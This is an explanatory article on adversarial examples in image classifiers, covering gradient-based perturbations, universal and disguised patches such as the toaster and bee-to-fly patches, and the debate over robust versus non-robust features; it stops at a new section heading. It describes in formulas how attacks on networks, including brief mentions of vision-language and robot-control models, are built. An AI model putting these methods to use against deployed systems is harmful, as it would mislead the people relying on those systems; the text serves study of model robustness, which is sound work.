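# How to tell whether an adversarial example fools a neural network through a feature people can see or through a hidden pattern

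## The question, and why looking at the image does not answer it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made or chosen so that a neural network gives an answer a person would call wrong. Researchers have studied them mostly in image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "bee" or "banana". Many adversarial examples look no different from ordinary photographs, but others contain something plainly out of place. For example, in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjusted the internal values of an image generator until it produced a patch, a small square picture, that made the classifier ResNet50 label photographs of bees as flies. To a person, the patch looks like a set of colourful balls.

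There are two possible explanations. The balls themselves may cause the error, because the network learned during training to associate round, colourful things beside a bee-like insect with the class "fly". In that case, other pictures of such things would have much the same effect. Or the balls may be incidental, and the network may be responding to a pattern of shading, edges and fine texture in the same pixels that people don't notice. A property that a person can see and describe, such as an object, a colour or a texture, is an interpretable feature. A pattern that affects the network but that a person does not notice or cannot describe is a hidden motif.

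Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) wrote in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* that even when an artificial adversarial feature is interpretable, it is "unclear without additional testing" whether it fools the network through what people can interpret in it or through hidden motifs.

The answer matters because each explanation predicts different failures. If the balls cause the error, the classifier should also misclassify bees near berries or balloons, and training it on more photographs of bees near such objects might fix the problem. If a hidden motif causes the error, those photographs would not remove the weakness, and the next patch to exploit it might contain no balls. Even when a visible cause has been correctly identified, the right repair can depend on how the error arose. Casper and colleagues separate errors that come from biased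 data (pictures of young children make their classifier label a two-seater bicycle as a tricycle) from errors that come from the way a network represents images (black and white birds make it more likely to answer "killer whale"). This distinction is useful only once someone has established that the children or the birds are the cause.

### How the attacks work

Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. For each image, the network assigns every class a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences add up to 1. The class with the highest confidence is the network's answer. An attacker starts with an image of one class, called the source class, and tries to change that answer. If the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance, it is called the target class.

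The usual method relies on the gradient. With a copy of the network, an attacker can compute for every pixel how the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and can then shift all the pixels in the helpful direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

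Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss that training reduces. The attacker adds $\eta$ to the image, which changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. On one ImageNet classifier, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the answer. That is about the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record, and a person cannot see it.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so little is enough with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, the score of the altered image is

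$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Setting $\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$ moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the score. The total rise is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. Each change is tiny, but $n$ is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the changes add up. The same paper argues that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in them too.

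A small experiment in that paper gives a clear example of a hidden pattern. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. For such a model, the worst possible perturbation is known exactly and is given by the plus and minus signs of the weights. Applying this pattern at a strength of 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern is the whole cause of the error, but a person who prints it out and studies it does not readily see anything related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

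Perturbations of this sort are faint and spread over the whole image. In keeping with that tradition, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a sample similar to the original that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. An adversarial patch does not need to preserve this similarity. The attacker replaces one region of the image with pixels of any value and leaves the rest unchanged. A patch is therefore visible and may depict something, which is why explanations based on visible features and hidden patterns compete most directly for patches.

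How much an attack can reveal about its cause also depends on whether it is targeted. A targeted attack must produce the target class, whereas an untargeted one succeeds with any wrong answer, so untargeted attacks can succeed much more often. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested attacks on four open vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The altered images disturbed 66.4% of the responses compared, but the concept the attacker wanted appeared, even loosely, in only 0.756%.

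The other distinction is between an attack on a single image and a universal attack, which has to work on many images the attacker has not seen. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found universal perturbations that are almost invisible. On large vision-language models, universal attacks are still harder to achieve than single-image attacks. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) attributes this to different images being sensitive in different places. An attack on one image can exploit accidental details of that image. When Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) fitted small patches to single photographs in *LaVAN* and then moved the patches by one pixel, the network returned to its original classification. A universal patch cannot depend on such details, so whatever produces the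 target class must lie in the patch itself, or in the patch together with something the source images share.

### The toaster patch

The best-known universal, targeted patch comes from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google. The team printed a psychedelic round sticker and placed it on a table next to a banana. The neural network VGG16 had classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before they added the sticker, and classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterward.

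To make the patch, Brown and colleagues searched for the pixels $p$ that give the highest value of

$$F(p) = \mathrm{mean}_{\,x,\,t,\,l} \; \log C_{\hat y}\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)$$

The operator $A$ rotates and rescales a patch $p$ by a random transformation $t$ and places it at a random location $l$ in a random training image $x$. The formula averages the logarithm of $C_{\hat y}$, the network's confidence in the target class $\hat y$ (here "toaster"), over all images, transformations and locations. The best patch is the one with the highest average, and gradient steps on the patch's pixels lead towards it. The formula has no term for whether the patch looks like a toaster or anything else.

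The team used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained some patches on one network and tested them on the same one, and trained others on all five together. Both are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the network. For a black-box attack, in which the attacker lacks that knowledge, they trained a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. They measured success for each patch size on 400 randomly chosen test images, placing the patch at a random position in each.

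The picture of a real toaster did far worse than the trained patches, even at larger sizes, according to the BBC's January 2018 news report *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech*. Brown and colleagues give the results as curves, from which Karmon and colleagues conclude that a white-box patch needs to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases. *Code from Adversarial Patch*, a public notebook by Brown, Mané and colleagues, contains a few runs with printed figures, in which each patch covered about a fifth of the picture. "Toaster" was the top-ranked class in 1 of 16 images with the real toaster, 15 of 16 with a white-box patch and 14 of 16 with a black-box patch. These samples are tiny and each comes from a different network, so they illustrate the gap but do not measure it. "Toaster" was among the network's five highest-ranked classes in 6 of the 16 images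 with the real toaster, so the photograph had some effect, but seldom enough to outrank the other objects in the scene.

*Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) later repeated the comparison over ten randomly chosen target classes, and the trained patches again beat a large pasted image of the class. When Casper and colleagues pasted natural photographs of the target class into other images as patches, the mean confidence in that class was 0.0024. Ten of their own patches, selected as the best of a hundred and then printed and photographed beside real objects, reached 0.312.

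The control rules out the simplest version of the visible explanation, that the patch works because it contains something recognisable as a toaster. A real toaster is more recognisable, yet it mostly fails. But the control does not prove that what the patch has and the real toaster lacks is invisible. The patch could be a caricature, with the chrome and slots exaggerated beyond anything in a photograph, and people can still see an exaggerated toaster. A blog post about the paper, also titled *Adversarial patch* (2018), gives much the same interpretation, joking that the patches capture the essence of a toaster better than a picture of one.

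The disguised patch is harder to explain as a caricature of a toaster. Brown and colleagues trained another patch under a peace-sign mask, with a penalty for differing from a tie-dye pattern. The result looks like a tie-dye peace sign, yet the attack kept much of its power. The blog's author, who had found the plain patches easy to recognize, could not see a toaster in this one. If the toaster-like appearance had been the whole cause, hiding it should have made the attack fail.

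According to Karmon and colleagues, a disguised patch has to cover about 35% of the image to work as well as a plain patch covering 10%. This may be because looking like a toaster helped the plain patch. It is equally possible that the penalty used to disguise the patch left the optimiser less freedom to arrange pixels, which would weaken a hidden pattern just as much. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only a few people, who knew what to look for, judged that the disguised patch no longer resembles a toaster. No one tested whether people who did not know the target class could guess it from the patch.

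More recent patches support the same conclusion as the peace sign. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) added training terms that make a patch look realistic, and reports that success rates stayed high, including the share of images classified as the chosen target class. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026), a universal patch for infrared images made CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, label one person as a zebra with 91.8% confidence and another as a giraffe. The patch was trained only to push the model's internal representation away from that of ordinary images of people, not to imitate an animal or any other object.

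Newer systems are also vulnerable to patches. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a single universal patch cut a robot-control model's success rate on simulated tasks from 98.25% to 5.75%. Earlier work had concentrated on a patch's appearance and neglected its location, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted ten existing patches, at three sizes and at every second pixel position, into all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

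Brown and colleagues think the attack works because the patch is more "salient" than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so a network must learn to pick out the most salient one. Karmon and colleagues doubted this explanation. They made patches covering only 2% of the image, took images that the network misclassified because of those patches, and adjusted all the pixels by gradient steps until the network gave the right answer again. If the patch worked by being salient, most of the adjustment should have fallen inside it. Much of it fell outside, and in two examples, with the targets "iPod" and "tree frog", the adjustments largely missed the patch. This suggests that salience isn't the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a gradient shows where small changes would most easily restore the right answer, which need not be where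 the error came from. Even if the patch is salient, that doesn't tell us whether people can see the feature that fools the network, because the patch could be salient for its toaster-like look or for a pattern nobody notices.

When Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell raise the possibility of hidden motifs, they cite *Adversarial Patch* and a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict a class in ordinary data but that a small change to the image can reverse. They do not say which part of *Adversarial Patch* they have in mind, but it is probably the pair of results above. The real toaster shows that a visible feature of the target class can be present without having the effect, and the peace sign shows that the effect can persist when that feature is no longer visible.

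### Errors of the eye in both directions

A perturbation that looks like noise can get much of its force from features people would recognise, so seeing nothing in it does not prove that it works through a hidden pattern. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) processed noise-like perturbations to reduce what was obscuring their content, and recognisable features emerged. It then used pixel-by-pixel annotations to cut those features out of the perturbations. The recognisable parts made a markedly stronger attack than the rest, although they covered a smaller area and changed the image less in total.

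A person's description of a patch also depends on what they have been told and the size at which they view it. One patch from Casper and colleagues has "pufferfish" as its target class but clearly depicts a crane, and the network also classifies it as a crane when it fills the whole image. The researchers, who knew the target, could still make out a pufferfish's colouring and patterning. They suspected that when the patch covers only part of an image, the crane's finer details fade and the pufferfish-like ones become more prominent. They also point out that finding a class in an image is a different task for someone who already knows which class to look for.

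Describing the bee patch proves little on its own about why it works. Casper and colleagues also trained a second patch to cause the same error, bee to fly, using Brown's method, which adjusts the pixels directly without an image generator. This patch shows fine, busy texture and no coherent objects, so a patch doesn't need colourful balls to produce the answer "fly". The balls may still cause the error in the first patch, because two patches can produce the same wrong answer in different ways.

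### The possible answers

An adversarial example may work through the visible feature, a hidden pattern, or both. If the colourful balls make the network mistake a bee for a fly, other images of colourful balls should do the same, and an otherwise identical patch without the balls should fail. If a hidden pattern is the cause, the error will remain when the balls are removed. The balls might also supply part of the push towards "fly" and the fine texture the rest, with neither sufficient alone. A test that removes only one of them would then make that one seem to be the sole cause.

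The last possibility is a visible feature that works only beside certain source images. Karmon and colleagues found that the effect of a patch can depend heavily on the picture around it. Their "iPod" patch succeeded on 91% of banana images but only 1% of bullet train images. Casper and colleagues found that training patches on bees and on traffic lights produced different features for the same target class, "fly". They interpreted the bee patch as working through a combination of bee features and colourful balls, and pasting a photograph of a traffic light beside a bee did produce the answer "fly". If that interpretation is right, the balls have no effect on their own, and an experimenter who tested them alone or beside a banana could wrongly conclude that they never have one.

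## Hidden patterns that really do predict the class

A hidden pattern can explain an error such as mistaking a bee for a fly only if the network has learned to respond to patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these faint patterns look like noise but can help a network classify new photographs. In ordinary collections of photographs, some of them appear more often with one class than with others, so a network trained for accuracy learns them alongside ears and wings. An attack can then change the network's answer by reversing a faint pattern, while the ears and wings stay as they were.

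Ilyas explained the idea simply in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, a news article in Communications of the ACM. If someone slightly changes the pixels of a floppy ear, the ear still indicates a dog. A pattern that "gives away the true class, but is very faint" is much easier to hide or to turn into the pattern of another class.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions use two classes, say dogs with the label $y = +1$ and cats with the label $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an image looks can be a feature, and so can the strength of some particular arrangement of light and dark pixels. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

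$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The average is positive when $f$ tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. A feature is robustly useful if it stays correlated with the label after an attacker has done the worst that the rules allow, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

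$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to the image, and "inf" means the lowest value of $y \cdot f$ that those changes can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose, for example, that half the images show dogs and half show cats, and that every image contains a faint checkerboard that makes pixels alternately 0.01 lighter and 0.01 darker on a scale from 0 to 1. The checkerboard lightens the top left pixel in 90% of dog images and darkens it in 90% of cat images. Let $f$ be $+1$ when that pixel is lightened and $-1$ when it is darkened. The average of $y \cdot f$ is then $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the checkerboard is a very useful feature.

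An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.015 can add the opposite checkerboard at that strength. This turns a contrast of $+0.01$ into $-0.005$ and lowers $y \cdot f$ by 1.5 in every image, so the average falls from 0.8 to $-0.7$. The pattern, which pointed to the right class in 90% of images before the attack, now points to the wrong class in all of them.

A floppy ear, by contrast, changes the brightness of a region by 0.3 and identifies the animal correctly in only 75% of images. The average of $y \cdot f$ for the ear is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The same attacker can lower this average by only $0.015 / 0.3 = 0.05$, to 0.45, and the ear still identifies the animal correctly in 75% of images.

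Ordinary training rewards a network for accuracy and nothing else, so in this example it would favour the checkerboard. Adversarial training instead minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$. At each step the network trains on the most damaging permitted version of each image. The checkerboard is then worse than useless, and the network has to rely on the ear. It gains resistance to the attack but loses accuracy on unaltered images, from 90% to 75% in this example.

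### Removing one sort of feature from the training data

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues could not delete the non-robust ones directly and used trained networks instead. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They repeated the main experiments on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

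"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a "robust dataset" made with an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph $x$, the researchers took another photograph at random and altered its pixels by gradient steps until the network's last layer before the output responded to it almost as it did to $x$. They then gave the altered photograph the label of $x$. The random photograph's original content has no connection with that label on average, so the features that still predict the label should be those that the adversarially trained network uses.

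A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of the normal test photographs correctly. Under an attack of size 0.25, its accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs. An attack's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

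The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. Most of the resulting images look like the random photographs they started from, so their labels appear wrong. A new network trained on this non-robust dataset still classified 87.7% of normal test photographs correctly, but only 0.8% under the attack of size 0.25. Both new networks were trained the same way, so the contrast between them suggests that vulnerability depends partly on what the training images contain.

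The separation is incomplete, however. Adversarial training on the original photographs gave 82.5% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 48.2% from the robust dataset. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced these experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found a larger gap under a stronger attack, with 61.6% accuracy from adversarial training and 2.0% from the robust dataset. They conclude that the robust images still contain non-robust features.

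### Training on images that look mislabelled

The most direct evidence for hidden patterns that predict the class comes from two further datasets, in which each image is an ordinary photograph with a small adversarial perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues trained a normal network $C$ on the original photographs. For each photograph $x$ they chose a target class $t$ and searched for

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}_C(x', t)$$

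The perturbed photograph is the image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that $C$ most readily classifies as $t$. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, and each search took 100 gradient steps. The researchers labeled each perturbed photograph $t$, trained a new network only on these images, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

In the random-label dataset, each photograph had a randomly chosen target class. In the fixed-label dataset, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat photograph had the label "deer" and every dog photograph had the label "frog".

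| Training images | Label | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random-label | Random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed-label | Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations in the fixed-label images are nearly invisible, so to a person every picture labelled "deer" would look like a cat. Someone who learned from these labels would call every cat in the test a deer and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, when guessing would give 10%. It had learned to recognise deer from altered photographs of cats, so whatever the attack added to the cats must also occur in real photographs of deer.

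That result would be hard to explain if the perturbations exploited only accidental faults in the first network, because learning to detect those faults would not have helped the second network classify normal photographs. In the random-label dataset, the visible content gives no information about the label, so someone who relied on it would score about 10%.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the new network followed the visible content. They relabeled each normal test photograph as the next class and counted how often the network's prediction matched that label. The network trained on the fixed-label images matched 16.2% of the time, so it learned something from the visible content, but less than it learned from the perturbations.

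When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the balance reversed. Small changes seldom alter such a network's answer, so the perturbations carried little information about the target class. The new network's predictions matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the correct ones only 5.8% of the time. This control is important because it changes only the source of the perturbations and keeps the same wrong labels and size limit.

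Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test photographs so heavily that good scores on them can come from repeated tuning. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, the random-label network still scored 55% and the fixed-label network 44%.

The other worry is that the second network merely copies the first. Eric Wallace raised it in a published discussion of the paper, and the paper's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They point out that the experiments also work when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first's weights. It may well be learning the same features, but that is their own hypothesis. Those features would help with normal photographs only if they predicted the class there.

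Wallace also trained networks on mislabelled data without adversarial perturbations, and they too did better than chance. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a mediocre classifier may label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and that a new network trained on that label learns the same association, which is often right. People can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels does not prove that the useful pattern is hidden. The case for hidden patterns in the fixed-label experiment depends on the perturbation being too small to notice and on the visible content pointing to the wrong class.

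This doesn't mean that every adversarial example works through patterns that predict the class, and Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

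### Visible features inside the perturbations

The random-label result is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features that the new network could learn from. He took ten features from an adversarially robust linear classifier, choosing ones he could prove withstand small changes to an image. He then trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only those features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

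The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88% instead, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. Robust features can produce roughly a quarter of the gain over guessing, which would give 10%. This is a minimum, since a more complex classifier might extract more from them.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and explain it with a small calculation. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1. Under random labels, the feature is at first uncorrelated with the label. The attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned label in every image, which creates a correlation of 0.1. This correlation is small but consistent across the whole dataset, and a network can learn from it.

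With fixed labels, the same shift isn't enough to make the correlation positive. Every dog has the label "cat" and every cat the label "dog", so the correlation starts at $-1$ and rises only to $-0.9$. A network that relied on this feature would learn the wrong rule. Goh's linear classifier did this on the fixed-label images and scored 6.81%, below chance. The 43.7% is therefore the better figure to cite for non-robust features, although it is lower.

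In the most recent replication, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. The new networks reached 59.24% on microscope images of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. This extends the effect beyond photographs of animals and vehicles. But Mouton and colleagues did not use fixed labels, so some of that accuracy may come from leaked robust features, which makes the two-class X-ray figure especially hard to interpret.

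They also measured how much accuracy a network loses without non-robust features. On clean tissue images, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when they blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better, with 45.78% accuracy against 24.89% for the normally trained one. The non-robust features evidently helped on clean images but failed when image quality changed.

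*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* raises a different challenge. It found recognisable shapes in perturbations that look like noise, and offers them as a partial explanation of the mislabelled-training result. If a perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as a deer contains a faint deer shape, a network trained on the perturbed image can learn about deer from a feature that people would recognise too.

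The fixed-label control rules out features of the original photograph that a small perturbation cannot reverse, but it does not answer this objection. A faint drawing of a deer is itself a small perturbation, so it can be present in every cat photograph labelled "deer". A person sees a cat in the photograph but may see a deer in a cleaned-up version of the perturbation. It is unknown how much of the 43.7% comes from such shapes.

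### Fine details that belong to visible things

A useful pattern that is too faint to notice may still be part of something people can see. For example, a network might recognise a dog from only the fine grain of its fur. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They could instead be artefacts of the dataset with no connection to the animal.

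To find out, Springer and colleagues trained networks on random-label and fixed-label images, which should teach them mainly non-robust features. They then tested them on images built like those of the robust dataset, in which only robust features should predict the class. If non-robust features were unrelated artefacts, building the images this way would have removed them, and the random-label network would do no better than chance. The fixed-label network would do worse than chance, because it had learned to associate visible features with the wrong classes.

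On nine-class ImageNet, the fixed-label network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images built with adversarially trained networks, where guessing gives about 11%. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, where guessing gives 10%. The ImageNet result is reasonably convincing, but the CIFAR-10 margin over guessing is thin.

The argument also assumes that the test images contain only robust features. But Crawford and colleagues found that images built this way keep some non-robust features, and these leftover artefacts could produce the same scores. Springer and colleagues have shown that hidden and visible patterns are probably connected in some cases, but they haven't shown what share of non-robust features belongs to visible objects.

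If the connection is common, the two explanations of a patch are harder to separate. Painting over the colourful balls in the bee patch would also remove the fine shading on their surfaces. If the patch then stopped working, the cause could be the balls as a person sees them or the shading alone. Someone who pasted in a different picture of balls might reproduce the shading by accident and wrongly credit the round, colourful shapes.

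### Patterns that help only one kind of training

All of these experiments used supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the same patterns help networks that learn without labels. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the matching method, which makes one image affect a network the way another does, and trained networks on each dataset with three label-free methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match two altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing parts of an image. A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

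After training networks with each of four methods, Li and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activations. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost. The lowest score among the four methods on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues' supervised networks had scored almost the same on both, 0.854 and 0.823.

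Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from a network trained by contrastive learning, and these features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways. Another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with them, while a supervised network reached 18.7%. A network trained by filling in missing parts reached 10.1%, which is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and not "real" features. They compare them to a meaningless mark added to every image of one class, which predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with the object. This is a fair objection to treating non-robust features as part of what defines a deer, but it weakens the hidden-pattern explanation of adversarial examples much less. ResNet50, which mistook the bee for a fly, learned from labelled photographs, so a shortcut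 that is useful only in labelled training can still cause its errors. The result does mean we can't assume that a pattern that fools one classifier will also matter to a network trained in some other way.

Li and colleagues did not repeat the fixed-label experiment with the other training methods, so they offer no competing explanation of the 43.7%.

### "Non-robust" does not mean "hidden"

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but calling a feature brittle and calling it incomprehensible are separate claims. Their definition covers brittleness, meaning that a permitted change can reverse the feature. It doesn't cover what people can see or understand, and their experiments did not test people.

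The checkerboard was non-robust because the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.015. With a limit of 0.005, the attack would have lowered its average of $y \cdot f$ only from 0.8 to 0.3, so the checkerboard would have counted as robust, even though it would have been just as hard to see. With a limit of 0.2, the floppy ear's average would have fallen from 0.5 to about $-0.17$, making it non-robust, but people could still have seen the ear in the original photograph.

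Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general version of this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes form clouds of points around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely each cloud spreads in each direction. The best classifier uses the sign of

$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$$

It therefore gives great weight to measurements that vary little within a class. Suppose one measurement has class centres at $+1$ and $-1$ with a standard deviation of 1, and another has them at $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are $1/1^2 = 1$ and $0.1/0.05^2 = 40$. An attacker who may move a point by 0.2 can shift the first measurement only a tenth of the way between its class centres, but the second all the way.

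The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distance that limits the attacker. Ilyas and colleagues show that, for a given total amount of variation, the attack does least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. Their calculation does not involve human perception.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out another gap in the definition. The sum of a robust, predictive feature and a fragile, meaningless one can be treated as a single feature. This feature predicts the class because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse it through its fragile part, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though it contains no fragile pattern that predicts anything. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows such a feature, but answer that it can't explain their results. In the fixed-label dataset,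 the attack would reverse only the meaningless part, and the new network would learn the wrong classes from the predictive part.

For patches, the term "non-robust" is even less help in telling visible features from hidden patterns. An attacker who uses a patch may replace every pixel in one region, and so can reverse what any feature entirely within that region indicates about the class. A floppy ear or colourful balls that the patch can cover therefore count as non-robust, even though people can see them.

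### From faint perturbations to visible patches

Patches are much larger changes than the perturbations in these experiments. For Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues limited perturbations to a size of 3. By the same measure, a patch that covers 10% of a 224-by-224-pixel image and changes each colour value there by 0.3 has a size of about 37. Engstrom and colleagues say that small perturbations like those in the experiments are only a small part of what a network should withstand. Showing that the findings apply to patches would take a separate argument.

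Patches might well use hidden patterns too, because they attack the same kind of network, trained on the same kind of photographs, so any hidden patterns the network has learned are available to the attacker. The basic method of making a patch does not favour visible patterns over hidden ones, and a patch can change the score a lot even though it covers only a small part of the image. In the linear calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, changing every pixel value by 0.007 raises the score by $0.007\,mn$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. Changing a tenth of the values by 0.3 raises it by $0.03\,mn$, about four times as much, if the weights in that region are of average size.

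But the same freedom also lets someone making a patch use visible features, for example by drawing a deer over a cat. With a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an attack cannot draw a convincing deer, so it has to use features that small changes can reverse. The small-perturbation experiments therefore show what networks respond to when large visible changes are forbidden, but they cannot show whether an optimiser would use visible features or hidden patterns if it could use either.

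A universal patch must also work on many different images and, in the method of Brown and colleagues, at random positions, sizes and angles. Some hidden patterns stop working under such changes. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network misclassifies and an adversarially trained one classifies correctly. These made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the networks. The researchers attribute the errors to hidden cues that happen to point to the wrong class.

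When they removed the finest detail from these photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. They then transferred the fine detail from one misclassified photograph to another that both networks had classified correctly. The second photograph took on the first one's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. To check the method, they also took misclassified photographs apart and reassembled them, and 99.9% kept their wrong label. The fine detail seems to mislead the network only in combination with the image it came from.

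The 31.8% does not measure the share of errors that hidden cues caused, because Zhang and colleagues selected photographs that the network had got wrong, and any alteration that changes some answers can only raise the score on them. When they cropped 2% from the edges, the network got about a third of the photographs it had misclassified right, but it got about as many others wrong. The transplant result is more informative because it compares the same fine detail in two settings.

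Even so, we can learn little from it about what an optimiser could build. These cues arose by accident in single photographs, and nobody had adjusted them to work elsewhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found almost invisible universal perturbations that work on many images, so a hidden pattern can be made to work beyond a single image in at least some conditions. A patch that has to work after rotation and resizing probably can't depend on details that need exact alignment, but it could use a coarser texture that people would still overlook.

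The bee patch is also harder to interpret because an image generator produced it. Ilyas and colleagues warn that pushing explanations of a network towards what looks meaningful can hide features that the network actually uses. A generator trained on photographs biases the patch in a similar way, since most of what it can produce resembles photographed objects. The patch may therefore contain colourful balls only because the generator tends to draw things like balls.

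## Checking whether the effect belongs to the data or to one network

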